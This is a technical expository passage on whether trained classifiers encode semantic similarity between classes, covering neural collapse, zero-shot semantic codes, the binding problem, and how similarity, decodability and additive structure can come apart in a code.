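Yang and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on four well-separated clouds of points with two clouds per label. After a certain number of training steps, two points from the same cloud have much more similar activations than two points from different clouds with the same label, because the hidden units align more with the centres of the clouds than with the noise around individual points. The theorem covers only one stage of training, so the activations of clouds with the same label could still merge later. In experiments, the effect appeared in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG, an older design without shortcut connections between layers, and its strength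 varied with the learning rate and the weight decay.

### Structure between labels

For cats, dogs and trucks, the more direct question is whether some pairs of classes with different labels end up closer together than others. Zhao and colleagues tracked this during training in three artificial languages in which the correct similarities are known. The first is the language of eight colour-shape combinations described earlier. Every input also contains a unique ID number, and the colours and shapes come in variants such as dark red and light red, so no two inputs are the same. The networks were transformers with one to eight layers and activations of 4 to 64 dimensions, trained for 10,000 epochs.

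Early in training, the activations for red circles were more similar to those for red squares and blue circles than to those for blue squares. This pattern was visible in the largest model at epoch 30, and in some models the correlation with the semantic similarity matrix came close to 1. That correlation then declined, while the correlation with the simplex matrix rose throughout training. The largest models reached the highest values of both correlations, so the early structure cannot be explained by a small network having to group its classes because it lacks the room to separate them.

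Inputs with the same label also share both attributes, so they are the most similar pairs under either hypothesis. In this language the two ideal matrices have a correlation of about 0.71, so even a completely collapsed network would have that correlation with the semantic matrix. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of inputs with different labels, and still found the early rise and later fall.

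In the second language, sentences follow a fixed template, and the subject and verb categories together determine which words can be the object. There are ten subject categories and ten verb categories, and some verb categories are much more common than others. The semantic structure again appeared early in training and then weakened, but some differences between labels persisted to the end. Zhao and colleagues attribute these differences to the unequal verb frequencies, which produce unequal distances even without semantics.

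The third language has a tree structure, marked by brackets, and the last word must belong to the same category as an earlier word chosen by the tree structure. In models trained on this language, the semantic structure peaked later and was still faintly present after 10,000 epochs. Models with only 8 or 16 dimensions kept more of it than wider ones. The 8-dimensional models did so partly because the language has 16 labels, and 16 equally spaced points need at least 15 dimensions. The 16-dimensional models have enough dimensions for this, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that in their case the harder task and the limited width together favour the coarser grouping.

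In the colour-shape language, the early and middle layers could keep semantic similarity while the last layer was moving towards a simplex. In the other two languages, the upper layers often had both strong semantic structure and strong label structure.

### Why the shared parts come first

To explain the sequence, Zhao and colleagues reduced the network to a *spherical bag-of-words model*. It has one learned vector for every ID, every colour and every shape. To process an input, it adds up the vectors that apply, which for red circle number 768 gives

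$$z = v_{768} + v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{circle}}$$

It then divides $z$ by its length, so that every activation lies on a sphere of radius 1, and computes the class scores from the result as usual. Unlike the unconstrained features model, this model accounts for what the inputs have in common.

The first theorem concerns a single step of gradient descent. It assumes that the initial predictions are nearly uniform, that the vectors $z$ have nearly the same length, and that hardly any activation points towards its own class's weight vector. It also fixes the weight vectors in a simplex. Each training input then pulls its activation towards the weight vector $w_k$ of its class. The vector for ID 768 occurs in one input and feels one pull. The vector for "red" occurs in all red inputs, so it moves towards the weight vectors of all the red classes at once. With $m$ inputs per class, the total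 change for a red circle is, apart from a small remainder, proportional to

$$(1+2m)\,w_{\text{red circle}} + m \sum_{k} w_k$$

where the sum runs over the classes that share exactly one attribute with red circles. Classes that share neither attribute do not contribute. The factors of $m$ are 2, 1 and 0, the same counts of shared attributes that make up the semantic similarity matrix.

The effect is large even in the four-class example. With 100 inputs per class, the changes for red circles and red squares are almost exactly at right angles, while the changes for red circles and blue squares point in almost opposite directions. In a simplex, both cosines would be −1/3. Although the loss has no term for colour, red inputs become alike because they share a parameter, and a parameter that affects hundreds of inputs receives a much larger total gradient than one that affects a single input.

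The second theorem concerns the end of training. Because every input has its own ID vector, the model can in principle give each input any activation, for example by setting all colour and shape vectors to zero and using only the ID vectors. Each input's loss is lowest when its activation points along the weight vector of its class. If gradient descent reaches a global minimum, the activations therefore form a simplex, and red circles are no longer similar to red squares.

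Zhao and colleagues did not prove that gradient descent reaches this end state, and neither theorem covers the steps between the first and the last. In simulations, though, the model's semantic similarity rose and then fell, as it did in the transformers. Without the normalisation, the activations keep their semantic structure even after training has converged. Two models trained on the same data with the same one-hot labels can therefore end up with different similarities because one of them divides its activations by their length.

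### Reconciling the two sets of experiments

Zhao and colleagues regard the structure in image classifiers as another case of the same temporary phase. Yang and colleagues still found structure after 1,000 epochs, which makes that reading doubtful, but much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. A correlation between similarity matrices depends on the size of the similarities, so it falls as the differences between related and unrelated classes shrink. Clustering depends only on whether a difference is larger than the noise around it, so the same network could score low on correlation and high on clustering.

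The merged-label experiment also differs in that it compares inputs with the same label. The loss doesn't push these apart, and once they are correctly classified it pulls them together only weakly. It constantly pushes inputs with different labels apart, so similarity between labels should fade sooner.

Another experiment by Yang and colleagues does concern different labels, and the order of events matched that in the artificial languages. They randomly split each CIFAR-10 class into two labels, so the network had to label some cats differently from others with no systematic difference between them. Early in training, the activations were converging on ten clusters, one for each kind of object. Later they moved towards 20, one for each label. At the end of training, the two halves of each class were still closer to each other than to the other classes, though less so than earlier.

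Longer training alone does not explain why networks kept less semantic structure on the colour-shape language than on photographs. The colour-shape networks trained for 10,000 epochs of one step each, whereas 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images take more than 10,000 steps at any batch size below 5,000. The data are a more likely cause. Each artificial input has an ID that makes it trivial to tell apart from every other input, but a network has to find some incidental detail in the pixels to treat two photographs of cats differently. The optimisers and architectures also differ, and nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

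### Related classes in ImageNet classifiers

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including many dog breeds and bird species, so it offers far more scope for semantic structure than ten kinds of object or eight coloured shapes. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, studied ten publicly available ImageNet classifiers, five of them convolutional networks and five vision transformers. For each classifier, they computed one minus the cosine between the weight vectors $w_k$ of every pair of classes. They then put the ten tables on a common scale, averaged them, and rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. They call the result a consensus distance.

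Related classes were close together. The nearest neighbours of "hen" were other birds, those of "holster" were weapons, and those of "coral reef" were sea creatures. Similar groups appeared in the individual classifiers, although the exact order of the neighbours varied. If these networks had collapsed completely, only random deviations from equal spacing would be left, and those would not place "hen" among other birds in one network after another.

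The consensus distance shows which classes are closer together but not by how much, because putting the tables on a common scale removes the size of the differences. It also describes weight vectors, which coincide with the class means only under collapse. The class means may well have more structure than the weights. In the CIFAR-100 networks of Koromilas and colleagues, the weight vectors had an effective rank of 89.7 and the class means only 57.1, so the weights were much closer to equal spacing.

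Bersch and colleagues then tested whether the distances affect how networks classify images. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto 260 backgrounds from which they had removed the original object, making about 954,000 composite images. For each image, they looked up the distance between the class of the pasted object and the class of the object it replaced. If the original object was a hen, a duck would count as near and a television as far. In all 35 networks they tested, accuracy fell as the distance grew, by 9 to 19 percentage points from the nearest pairs to the farthest, with a mean of 14.5.

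About 10 points of the drop remained after Bersch and colleagues adjusted for the object's size and position and for the difficulty of each background and each cut-out, so clumsy pasting does not fully explain it. The drop is an average over backgrounds, and for 76 of the 260, mostly scenes with human-made surroundings, accuracy tended to rise with distance.

Part of the effect comes from how a classifier computes its scores. If a farmyard background moves the activation towards the weight vector for "hen", it also raises the scores of all classes with similar weight vectors, which makes a duck easier to recognise and a television harder. Networks given only the background showed the same pattern. When they gave a wrong answer, it was among the 25 nearest neighbours of the missing object's class about 25% of the time, compared with 2.9% by chance.

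One might suspect a circular argument, since eight of the 35 networks had contributed to the distance. But accuracy also fell by 13.3 points in the 21 networks from unrelated families. And it fell when Bersch and colleagues derived the distance from entirely different networks, which had learned from images without any labels and to which they had added linear probes for the ImageNet classes. Other ways of measuring distance gave different curves:

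| Source of the distance between classes | Accuracy as the distance grows |
|---|---|
| Weight vectors of ten classifiers | falls by 14.5 points |
| Weight vectors of probes on networks trained without labels | falls by 12.0 points |
| Resemblance between example images | falls, then rises to about 2 points above its starting value |
| CLIP's vectors for the names of the classes | falls, then rises above its starting value |
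| Number of steps between the classes in WordNet | falls, then rises |

WordNet is a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy, so its distances are taxonomic. The classifiers' errors follow neither that hierarchy nor the relations between the class names. The comparison of example images is evidence against the structure being visual, because it used the activations of one of the networks to which the probes had been added and still did not produce the decline. The arrangement of classes that a network learns in order to tell them apart does predict the errors. Two classes are close in this arrangement if the same evidence counts in favour of both, whether it comes from the object or its usual surroundings.

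### Agreement with human judgements

Whether such an arrangement counts as "semantic" depends partly on whether people would agree with it. Yang and colleagues thought their network's groupings matched human intuition, but they judged this by eye from a few plots. Bersch and colleagues did not compare their distances with human judgements.

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler et al., 2023) makes that comparison for vision models in general, using a task in which people see three images and pick the odd one out. A model's choice is the image left over after pairing the two with the most similar activations. The training data and objective considerably affected how often models and people agreed, while model size and architecture had almost no effect. A suitable linear transformation of the activations improved agreement substantially. As the previous section showed,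 such a transformation need not change any prediction, so a model may contain the information that people use but weight it differently in the distances between its activations.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) found that vision models do not capture all levels of human categories, which range from fine distinctions between similar objects to broad ones such as living versus non-living things. Training the models on simulated human judgements made them match people more closely. Similarity in a classifier thus partly matches similarity in meaning, but a network that places hens near ducks may also place them near farm equipment for reasons unrelated to taxonomy.

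As the observation about cats, dogs and trucks suggests, a classifier need not give related classes similar activations, and in the colour-shape language large transformers gave them almost no similarity. But it is false as a general claim that related classes do not have similar activations in trained classifiers. Some networks approach that limit in their last layer after long training, but ordinary classifiers with many classes usually do not reach it. The second premise of the argument against classifiers therefore has to be checked for each network, at the layer and stage of training in question.

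## Semantic codes: describing a class by its attributes

One-hot labels do not place cats near dogs, but a designer can do so with a *semantic code*, which describes each class by meaningful attributes or by a vector that reflects meaning. Such codes can let a classifier name a class it has never seen, so researchers usually contrast them with ordinary classifiers when arguing about composition.

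### Four ways to describe a dog

The simplest semantic code is a list of attributes. *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes* (Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues, 2009) gives an example with five questions about each animal: is it furry, does it have a tail, can it breathe underwater, is it carnivorous, and does it move slowly? The code for a dog is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0). The entries can also be graded. If "big" is 0 for rats and monkeys and 1 for whales, the code treats rats and monkeys as the same size. Values such as 2 for rats, 10 for monkeys and 90 for whales keep the order, as *Evaluation of Output Embeddings for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (Akata, Reed and colleagues, 2014) points out.

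A second option is a vector learned from text. Word2Vec, for example, trains a small network to predict words from the words around them, and keeps some of the trained weights as a vector for each word. The few hundred entries in the vector for "dog" need not correspond to attributes a person could name, but words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. Word2Vec is itself a classifier with one output per word, so a semantic code can come from much the same kind of training that is said to be unable to produce one.

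A dog also has a position in the WordNet hierarchy. Dogs and wolves are two steps apart because both are canines. Dogs and cats are four steps apart because their closest shared category, carnivores, is one level higher. Akata and colleagues turn these positions into a code by listing each class's similarity to every other class.

The fourth kind of code is a sum of *role-filler bindings*. It pairs each role, such as "coat colour", with the value that fills it, such as "brown". Ruffino, Karunaratne and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Classification using Hyperdimensional Computing*, give every role and every value its own long random vector of 1s and −1s. They bind a role to a value by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry, written $\odot$, and add up the results. Part of the code for a brown dog with a black nose would be

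$$\text{dog} = \text{coat} \odot \text{brown} + \text{nose} \odot \text{black}$$

To recover the colour of the coat, one multiplies this vector by "coat" again. Every entry of $\text{coat} \odot \text{coat}$ is 1, so the first term becomes "brown". The second term becomes $\text{coat} \odot \text{nose} \odot \text{black}$, which is almost at right angles to every colour vector, because long random vectors nearly always are. The colour vector closest to the result is therefore brown. For a black dog with a brown nose, the same procedure returns black. A plain sum of the vectors for coat, nose, brown and black would be identical for both dogs.

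Ruffino and colleagues describe birds in this way, with 28 roles such as crown colour and 61 values such as blue. These 89 random vectors are enough to build all 312 attributes in a standard dataset of bird species. But binding puts the vectors for "blue crown" and "blue wing" almost at right angles, so at the level of attributes, two blue parts are no more similar in this code than a blue part and a brown one.

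### Naming a class without having seen it

Recognising a class with no training examples is called *zero-shot learning*. The method of Palatucci and colleagues needs two things: labelled inputs for some classes, and a table with the semantic code of many more. It works in two steps:

$$\text{input} \xrightarrow{\;S\;} \text{predicted attributes} \xrightarrow{\;L\;} \text{class with the nearest code}$$

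To train $S$, they replace each class label with its code and fit one predictor per attribute. $L$ needs no training inputs because it only looks up the nearest entry in the table.

For example, a training set might contain rabbits (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), sharks (0, 1, 1, 1, 0) and tortoises (0, 1, 0, 0, 1), with the attributes in the order of the five questions above. The table also contains dogs (1, 1, 0, 1, 0), which are not in the training set. Given a photograph of a sleeping dog, the predictors might get every attribute right except the last, and output (1, 1, 0, 1, 1). This differs from the code for dogs in one entry, from those for rabbits and tortoises in two, and from that for sharks in three, so the answer is still "dog". With one-hot labels, the single predictor for "dog" would have had a target of 0 for every training image.

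Recognising dogs here is a form of compositional generalisation, because a dog is a new combination of familiar attributes. It has the same weakness as the blue-square test, since the only carnivores in the training set live in water. A "carnivorous" predictor that had learned to detect water would be correct on every training image but output 0 for the dog, and the nearest code would then be "rabbit".

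Palatucci and colleagues proved a bound on how many training examples their method needs. When a class's code differs more from its neighbours' codes, the second step can still identify the class with more attributes predicted wrongly, so the predictors need fewer examples. The learning theory behind the bound guarantees accuracy only on new inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs, which does not include unseen classes. The bound therefore depends on the assumption that the attribute predictors still work on new combinations of attributes.

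Their experiment tested whether predictors do so in practice, using brain scans instead of photographs. Nine people each looked at 60 nouns with line drawings, five nouns from each of 12 categories such as animals and vehicles, and thought about each object's properties. Functional MRI measured their brain activity at about 20,000 locations. The researchers averaged six scans per word, kept 500 of the locations, and predicted the attributes from them by linear regression. They compared two codes. One was online workers' answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, to 218 questions such as "can you hold it?" The other was how often each noun appeared with each of the 5,000 most frequent words in a huge collection of text.

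In the main test, they withheld two words, trained on the other 58, and had the method decide which of the two words each withheld scan belonged to. Across all 1,770 word pairs, it was right 80.9% of the time with the human answers and 69.7% with the text statistics, compared with 50% for guessing. In a harder test, they withheld one word and added it to a list of 940 other nouns. The method picked the correct word in 26 of 540 attempts with the human answers and 22 with the text statistics, while guessing would get fewer than one right on average. Many of the wrong answers were close in meaning to the correct word. For one participant, the best match for "truck" was "jeep", and for "celery" it was "beet".

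When the alternatives were the 59 training words instead, the method picked the withheld word 12 times in 540, barely more than the 9 expected by chance. Palatucci and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards the attribute values of the training words. A code may therefore be good enough to tell new classes from each other but not from the training classes.

Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) introduced a similar method for photographs in *Learning To Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*. They assembled *Animals with Attributes*, a dataset of more than 30,000 images of 50 kinds of animal, each described by 85 attributes, and showed that a system could detect animals for which it had no training images.

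### A different output layer on the same activations

A semantic code doesn't require a different kind of network. Akata and colleagues took the activations of GoogLeNet, an ordinary ImageNet classifier, and scored each class $y$ by

$$h^\top M \varphi(y)$$

where $h$ is the activation, $\varphi(y)$ is the semantic code of the class, and $M$ is a matrix learned from the training classes. The weight vector of class $y$ is therefore $M\varphi(y)$. If $\varphi(y)$ is a one-hot vector, this is one column of $M$, which training can set independently for each class, as in an ordinary output layer. If $\varphi(y)$ is a list of attributes, $M$ has one column per attribute, and the weight vector for "dog" is the sum of the columns for "furry", "has a tail" and "carnivorous". The classifier can therefore compute weights for any class with a known description.

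Akata and colleagues trained $M$ on 40 of the 50 kinds of animal and tested it on the other ten. With graded attributes, it classified 66.7% of the images correctly, although GoogLeNet had been trained on one-hot labels. This is evidence against the claim that such activations are useless for new combinations. It is not conclusive, because ImageNet's classes include chimpanzees and leopards, two of the ten test animals, so GoogLeNet had already learned to recognise some of the animals that were new to $M$.

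Ruffino and colleagues also started from a network trained on ImageNet, a ResNet-50. They trained it further, first to predict bird attributes and then to match images with the bound codes of 150 species. The network correctly classified 63.8% of images of 50 other species. Akata and colleagues had reached 50.1% with plain attribute lists and the same numbers of species, but the networks and training differ too much to credit the improvement to binding.

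### Text in place of attribute tables

CLIP, the image-and-caption model mentioned earlier, replaces the attribute table with a second network that turns text into vectors. Training makes the vector of each image similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of other captions. To build a classifier, one writes a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and uses its vector $t_y$ as the class's weight vector. With image and text vectors scaled to length 1, the probability of class $y$ for an image with vector $v$ is

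$$p_y = \frac{e^{\,v \cdot t_y/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,v \cdot t_j/\tau}}$$

as *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) sets out. This is the softmax of an ordinary classifier without the constants $b_k$, and the number $\tau$ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. CLIP's loss treats every caption but the correct one as equally wrong, just as one-hot labels treat classes. But all captions pass through the same text network, so what it learns from captions about wolves can affect its vector for "dog".

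*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that the original CLIP reached 76.2% on ImageNet in this way. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 85.4% on ImageNet and 88.2% on ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects, for a model with 1.9 billion parameters in its image network. That model scored only 41.1% on iNaturalist, which covers thousands of plant and animal species. SigLIP 2, a comparable model, scored 85.0%, 88.0% and 31.5% on the three datasets. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (late 2026) still used both families of models as strong reference points.

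"Zero-shot" has a weaker meaning here than in the experiments with brain scans and animals. It means that the model has not trained on the test dataset's labelled images, but its training data may well include the same kinds of object. Perception Encoder learned from 5.4 billion images with text, which no doubt include many dogs. Its ImageNet accuracy shows how well text can supply class weights, but not how well the model handles new combinations.

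Class weights can also help connect images with text. Each weight vector in an ordinary classifier points roughly towards the activations of its class, and each class has a name, so the vector and the name can be used as an image-text pair. *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes* (2026) uses such pairs from classifiers with thousands of classes to link an image network to a separate text network. Adding them to ordinary captioned photographs consistently improved zero-shot accuracy. The method only requires each weight vector to be near the activations of its own class, so the improvement does not show that related classes are close together.

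### The choice of code

Someone has to choose which attributes a code describes. The 85 attributes in Animals with Attributes come from a table that Osherson and colleagues published in a psychology article in 1991, according to ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009). A poor choice can make classes indistinguishable. The five questions above give cats and dogs the same code, because both are furry, tailed, carnivorous, fast and unable to breathe underwater. More attributes solve the problem but take more work to collect, especially for classes that differ only in detail.

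Text makes the work easier, but researchers still have to choose the wording. The name "crane" could refer to a bird or a machine, and "boxer" to a dog or an athlete. For the original CLIP, better wording and averaging over several sentences per class raised ImageNet accuracy by almost five percentage points.

The best code also depends on the task. Akata and colleagues compared six codes using the same GoogLeNet activations, with these accuracies on unseen classes:

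| Code | 10 animals | 50 bird species | 28 dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded attributes | 66.7% | 50.1% | – |
| Yes-or-no attributes | 52.0% | 37.8% | – |
| Word2Vec | 51.2% | 28.4% | 19.6% |
| GloVe, another kind of word vector | 58.8% | 24.2% | 17.8% |
| Word counts from Wikipedia articles | 44.9% | 22.1% | 33.0% |
| WordNet hierarchy | 51.2% | 20.6% | 24.3% |

Graded attributes were the best code where they existed, but the ranking of the other codes varied by dataset. Word counts were the worst text-based code for animals and birds but the best for dogs. One likely reason is that bird species have unique scientific names, which the researchers substituted for the common names before learning the word vectors. They couldn't do this for dog breeds, which all share one scientific name.

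Different codes also ranked different pictures of the same animal highest. For chimpanzees, the attribute code ranked pictures of them in trees highest, while GloVe ranked pictures of groups highest. Combining attributes with text and hierarchy raised accuracy on animals to 73.9%, so the codes contained partly different information.

Images involve a similar choice. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an image network that takes a written instruction along with the picture. The network scored 49.32% on ImageNet without an instruction and 68.18% with the instruction "Classify the main object." The pictures and weights were the same in both cases, but the activations produced with the instruction suited the task much better.

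### Which attribute belongs to which object

An attribute list works well for one object, but with several objects it does not record which attributes go together. This is known as the *binding problem*. In the earlier code with one neuron each for red, blue, circle and square, a red circle next to a blue square activates all four neurons, and so does a blue circle next to a red square. As Olah notes, the conjunctive code, which has one neuron per colour-shape pair, distinguishes the two scenes because each activates different neurons.

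The problem is worse for relations. In an example from Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, the sum of a "duck" vector and a "capybara" vector is the same whether the duck is sitting on the capybara or the capybara on the duck. One solution is to transform each vector according to its role before adding them. If the matrix $A$ marks the animal on top and $B$ the one below, the two scenes become

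$$A\,\text{duck} + B\,\text{capybara} \qquad\text{and}\qquad A\,\text{capybara} + B\,\text{duck}$$

If $A$ and $B$ are random rotations of a high-dimensional space, these vectors are clearly different, and one can still read off which animal is on top. But the space now has to hold two nearly independent vectors for every animal, so errors in reading them increase.

Another solution is to multiply every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. This *outer product* keeps the order and allows exact recovery, but the product of two 1,000-entry vectors has a million entries. Entry-by-entry multiplication, as in the bird codes, is one of many ways to compress it. Wattenberg and Viégas report mixed evidence on whether trained networks use such products, including largely negative results for CLIP. They consider sums of transformed vectors more plausible in transformers, whose attention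 layers compute something similar.

### Animals and attributes as rival descriptions

People designed all these codes. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argues that finding the meaningful directions in a trained network's activations may not reveal a single code that the network uses, even if every meaningful quantity in the network corresponds to a direction.

Bushnaq imagines a language model with directions for a thousand animals within a 50-dimensional subspace of its activation space. Directions for 50 attributes, such as size and furriness, span the same subspace. Some circuits (small groups of weights that perform one function) read the animal directions, for instance to look up facts about elephants. Others read the attribute directions, for instance to infer that a furry animal may trouble people with allergies.

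A two-dimensional version shows the difficulty. Let "furry" be (1, 0) and "large" be (0, 1), and let "bear" be (0.6, 0.8). The activation for a bear is then

$$(0.6, 0.8) = 1 \times \text{bear} = 0.6 \times \text{furry} + 0.8 \times \text{large}$$

Each description is complete on its own. A circuit that reads the bear direction gets 1, and circuits that read the attributes get 0.6 and 0.8. But adding all three contributions gives (1.2, 1.6), twice the actual activation. Halving all the coefficients fixes the sum, but then they no longer match the values the circuits read.

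Using only one of the two descriptions also makes some simple circuits look complicated. If we describe the full model by its attributes, a circuit that looks up a fact about elephants appears to have 50 connections, one for each attribute, while a circuit that reads size appears to have a thousand if we describe the model by its animals. Bushnaq concludes that neither set of directions, nor the two combined, is the basis in which the network computes.

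One objection is that the animals in this example are not separate features. If "elephant" is only a sum of attributes, the attributes are the basic units, and the model cannot represent an elephant apart from what elephants are like. Bushnaq agrees that the elephant cannot be separated from its attributes, but argues that the elephant direction is still needed because some circuits respond to that particular combination. The model can also represent a tiny elephant by adding "tiny" to "elephant". Each direction would typically change the other's reading by about $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.14, so a circuit for facts about elephants would still respond.

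The argument is a thought experiment, and Bushnaq is guessing that such cases are common, on the grounds that a network's many circuits have little reason to share a basis. But even the possibility undermines the idea that a network must have one correct semantic code. A successful probe for the attribute "furry" or for "bear" as a unit does not rule out that later layers read the other.

A classifier's last layer applies only the class weights to the activations. The activations may contain attributes that the network does not use until someone adds an output layer that uses them, as Akata and colleagues did with GoogLeNet. Whether the new layer works on unseen combinations depends on how the attributes are arranged in the activations, which the term "semantic" does not specify.

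## Similar, decodable and additive: three different properties

In the argument against classifiers, "semantic structure" can mean similarity, decodability or additive structure. Whether a colour readout works on a blue square depends mostly on additive structure, where each activation is the sum of one vector per attribute.

### How to measure each property

*Similarity* is measured by the correlation with the semantic similarity matrix of shared attributes, computed only over pairs of different classes. A correlation of 1 then means that two classes with a shared attribute are always more similar than two classes without one, but the difference can be tiny.

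*Decodability* is the accuracy of a linear probe trained on examples of every combination. In their 2025 experiments, Uselis and colleagues trained probes on pooled data from combinations the network had seen and combinations it had not, then tested them on new images.

*Additive structure* means that each factor value has one vector, which stays the same in every combination:

$$h_{\text{blue square}} = u_{\text{blue}} + u_{\text{square}}$$

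With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 vectors then account for 100 activations. The individual vectors are not unique, since adding something to every colour vector and subtracting it from every shape vector leaves the sums unchanged. Researchers therefore subtract the overall mean $\bar h$ first, and estimate the vector for "blue" by averaging the centred activations of all blue things. If $\hat h$ is the mean plus the estimated vectors for an input's colour and shape, the fit is

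$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means the activations are exactly additive, and 0 means the sums predict them no better than the overall mean does.

A high $R^2$ can be misleading if one factor accounts for most of the variation. Uselis and colleagues (2026) construct a code that contains no information about the second of two factors and still has an $R^2$ of 0.991. After *whitening*, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, the $R^2$ drops to 0.564. Whitening does not lower the $R^2$ of a truly additive code.

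They also check whether different factors are *orthogonal*, meaning that the step from red to blue is at right angles to the step from circle to square. This condition applies only between factors, so the vectors for red, orange and blue can have any arrangement among themselves, as can those for cats, dogs and trucks. A network could place the three kinds of object equally far apart, add a colour vector to each, and be perfectly additive. So if cats are no closer to dogs than to trucks, that is not evidence against additive structure.

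With two colours and two shapes, there is a simple test for additive structure. Changing red to blue must move the activation by the same amount in the same direction for circles as for squares:

$$h_{\text{blue circle}} - h_{\text{red circle}} = h_{\text{blue square}} - h_{\text{red square}}$$

In other words, the four activations must form a parallelogram.

### A colour probe on four classes

Suppose a network has collapsed completely on the four classes, so that they form a regular tetrahedron. Red circles are at (1, 1, 1), red squares at (1, −1, −1), blue circles at (−1, 1, −1) and blue squares at (−1, −1, 1). The step from red to blue is (−2, 0, −2) for circles and (−2, 0, 2) for squares. These steps are at right angles, so the code fails the parallelogram test.

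Colour is still decodable. The conjunctive code with one neuron per class has the same geometry once centred, and in that code a probe with weights (−1, −1, 1, 1) gives −1 for both red classes and +1 for both blue ones.

If the probe is trained without blue squares, many probes can separate red from blue in the remaining three classes, so the result depends on which one training selects. Gradient descent on the usual loss for two-way classification tends towards the *maximum-margin* probe, a known result that Uselis and colleagues use in their 2026 proofs. Its boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. Equivalently, it has the smallest weights that give every red class in training a score of −1 or lower and every blue class in training a score of +1 or higher.

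If the constant is $b$, the weights for the two red classes must be $-1-b$ and the weight for blue circles $1-b$. The weight for the blue-square neuron is zero, since that neuron is never active during training. The sum of the squared weights is $2(1+b)^2 + (1-b)^2$, which is smallest at $b = -1/3$. The probe's score is therefore

$$-\tfrac{2}{3}h_1 - \tfrac{2}{3}h_2 + \tfrac{4}{3}h_3 + 0\,h_4 - \tfrac{1}{3}$$

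The colour probe is correct on all three training classes, but it gives the blue square a score of −1/3, which means "red", because the blue square is equally far from the three training classes and two of them are red. A shape probe trained in the same way classifies the blue square as a circle, because two of the three training classes are circles. Together, the probes classify a blue square as a red circle, the one class that shares neither its colour nor its shape. Without the constant, the score would be exactly 0, which favours neither label.

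The outcome is different in the additive code, where the four neurons stand for red, blue, circle and square. The maximum-margin colour probe fitted to the same three classes has weights (−1, 1, 0, 0) and a constant of zero. It correctly gives the blue square +1, because the step from red to blue is the same for squares as for circles.

### Having one property without another

Three more codes show how strongly a code can have one property while lacking another. In the first, each class keeps its own neuron, but four extra entries contain a faint copy of the additive code, which adds 0.1 to the inner product of two classes for each attribute they share. The correlation with the semantic similarity matrix is then 1, although the classes are still almost equally far apart. The colour probe still classifies the blue square as red. The probe's score for the square becomes positive only when each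 shared attribute adds more than 0.5, and by then $R^2$ is above 0.8.

Another code has a single entry, −1 for red and +1 for blue. It is exactly additive, with a shape vector of zero, and the colour probe classifies blue squares correctly, but no probe can decode shape from it.

The last code is additive, but its colour and shape directions are not perpendicular. Red circles are at (0, 0), blue circles at (1, 0), red squares at (−1, 1) and blue squares at (0, 1). These points form a parallelogram, but a red circle is closer to a blue square than to a red square. Adding the two coordinates gives 0 for both red classes and 1 for both blue ones, so a probe can classify colour perfectly. But the maximum-margin probe fitted to the first three classes uses only the first coordinate and classifies the blue square as red.

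| Code | Correlation with shared attributes | Decodable from all four classes | $R^2$ | Colour score for the unseen blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equidistant | none | colour and shape | 0.67 | −0.33 (red) |
| Equidistant with a faint additive part | 1 | colour and shape | 0.71 | −0.25 (red) |
| Colour only | 0.5 | colour | 1 | +1 (blue) |
| Additive, oblique factors | 0.71 | colour and shape | 1 | −1 (red) |
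| Additive, orthogonal factors | 1 | colour and shape | 1 | +1 (blue) |

The correlations use inner products of centred activations. In the equidistant code, these inner products are the same for every pair, so there is no pattern to correlate.

Activations can also be decodable without being additive when each factor has many values. A set of linear probes divides the activation space into cells, one for each combination of values, and every probe is correct as long as each activation lies somewhere in its own cell. Uselis and colleagues moved activations within their cells to construct two- and three-dimensional codes from which probes can decode both factors perfectly, but whose $R^2$ is only between 0.32 and 0.83.

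### How additive an equidistant code appears

The $R^2$ is as high as 0.67 for a code with no shared parts because there are only four classes. The general case, with $n$ colours and $n$ shapes and a separate neuron for each of the $n^2$ combinations, shows why.

The average activation for one colour has a squared length of $1/n$, and subtracting the overall mean reduces this to $1/n - 1/n^2$. Summed over all $n^2$ combinations, the colour vectors account for $n^2(1/n - 1/n^2) = n-1$ units of variation. The shape vectors account for another $n-1$, and the two amounts add up because the averaged colour and shape vectors are at right angles. Each activation is at a squared distance of $1 - 1/n^2$ from the mean, so the total variation is $n^2 - 1$. Hence

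$$R^2 = \frac{2(n-1)}{n^2-1} = \frac{2}{n+1}$$

This is 0.67 for two values per factor, 0.5 for three and 0.18 for ten. The formula also applies to a fully collapsed network with one class per combination, because shifting, rotating or uniformly rescaling all the activations does not change $R^2$. An $R^2$ of 0.6 is therefore below that of an equidistant code on a two-by-two grid, but would indicate substantial additive structure on a ten-by-ten grid.

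The derivation also shows that orthogonality alone is little evidence of additivity. In an equidistant code, the averaged colour vectors are exactly orthogonal to the averaged shape vectors, even though the activations are far from being sums of them. One therefore has to measure $R^2$ as well as orthogonality.

### Decodable but not transferable in brains and networks

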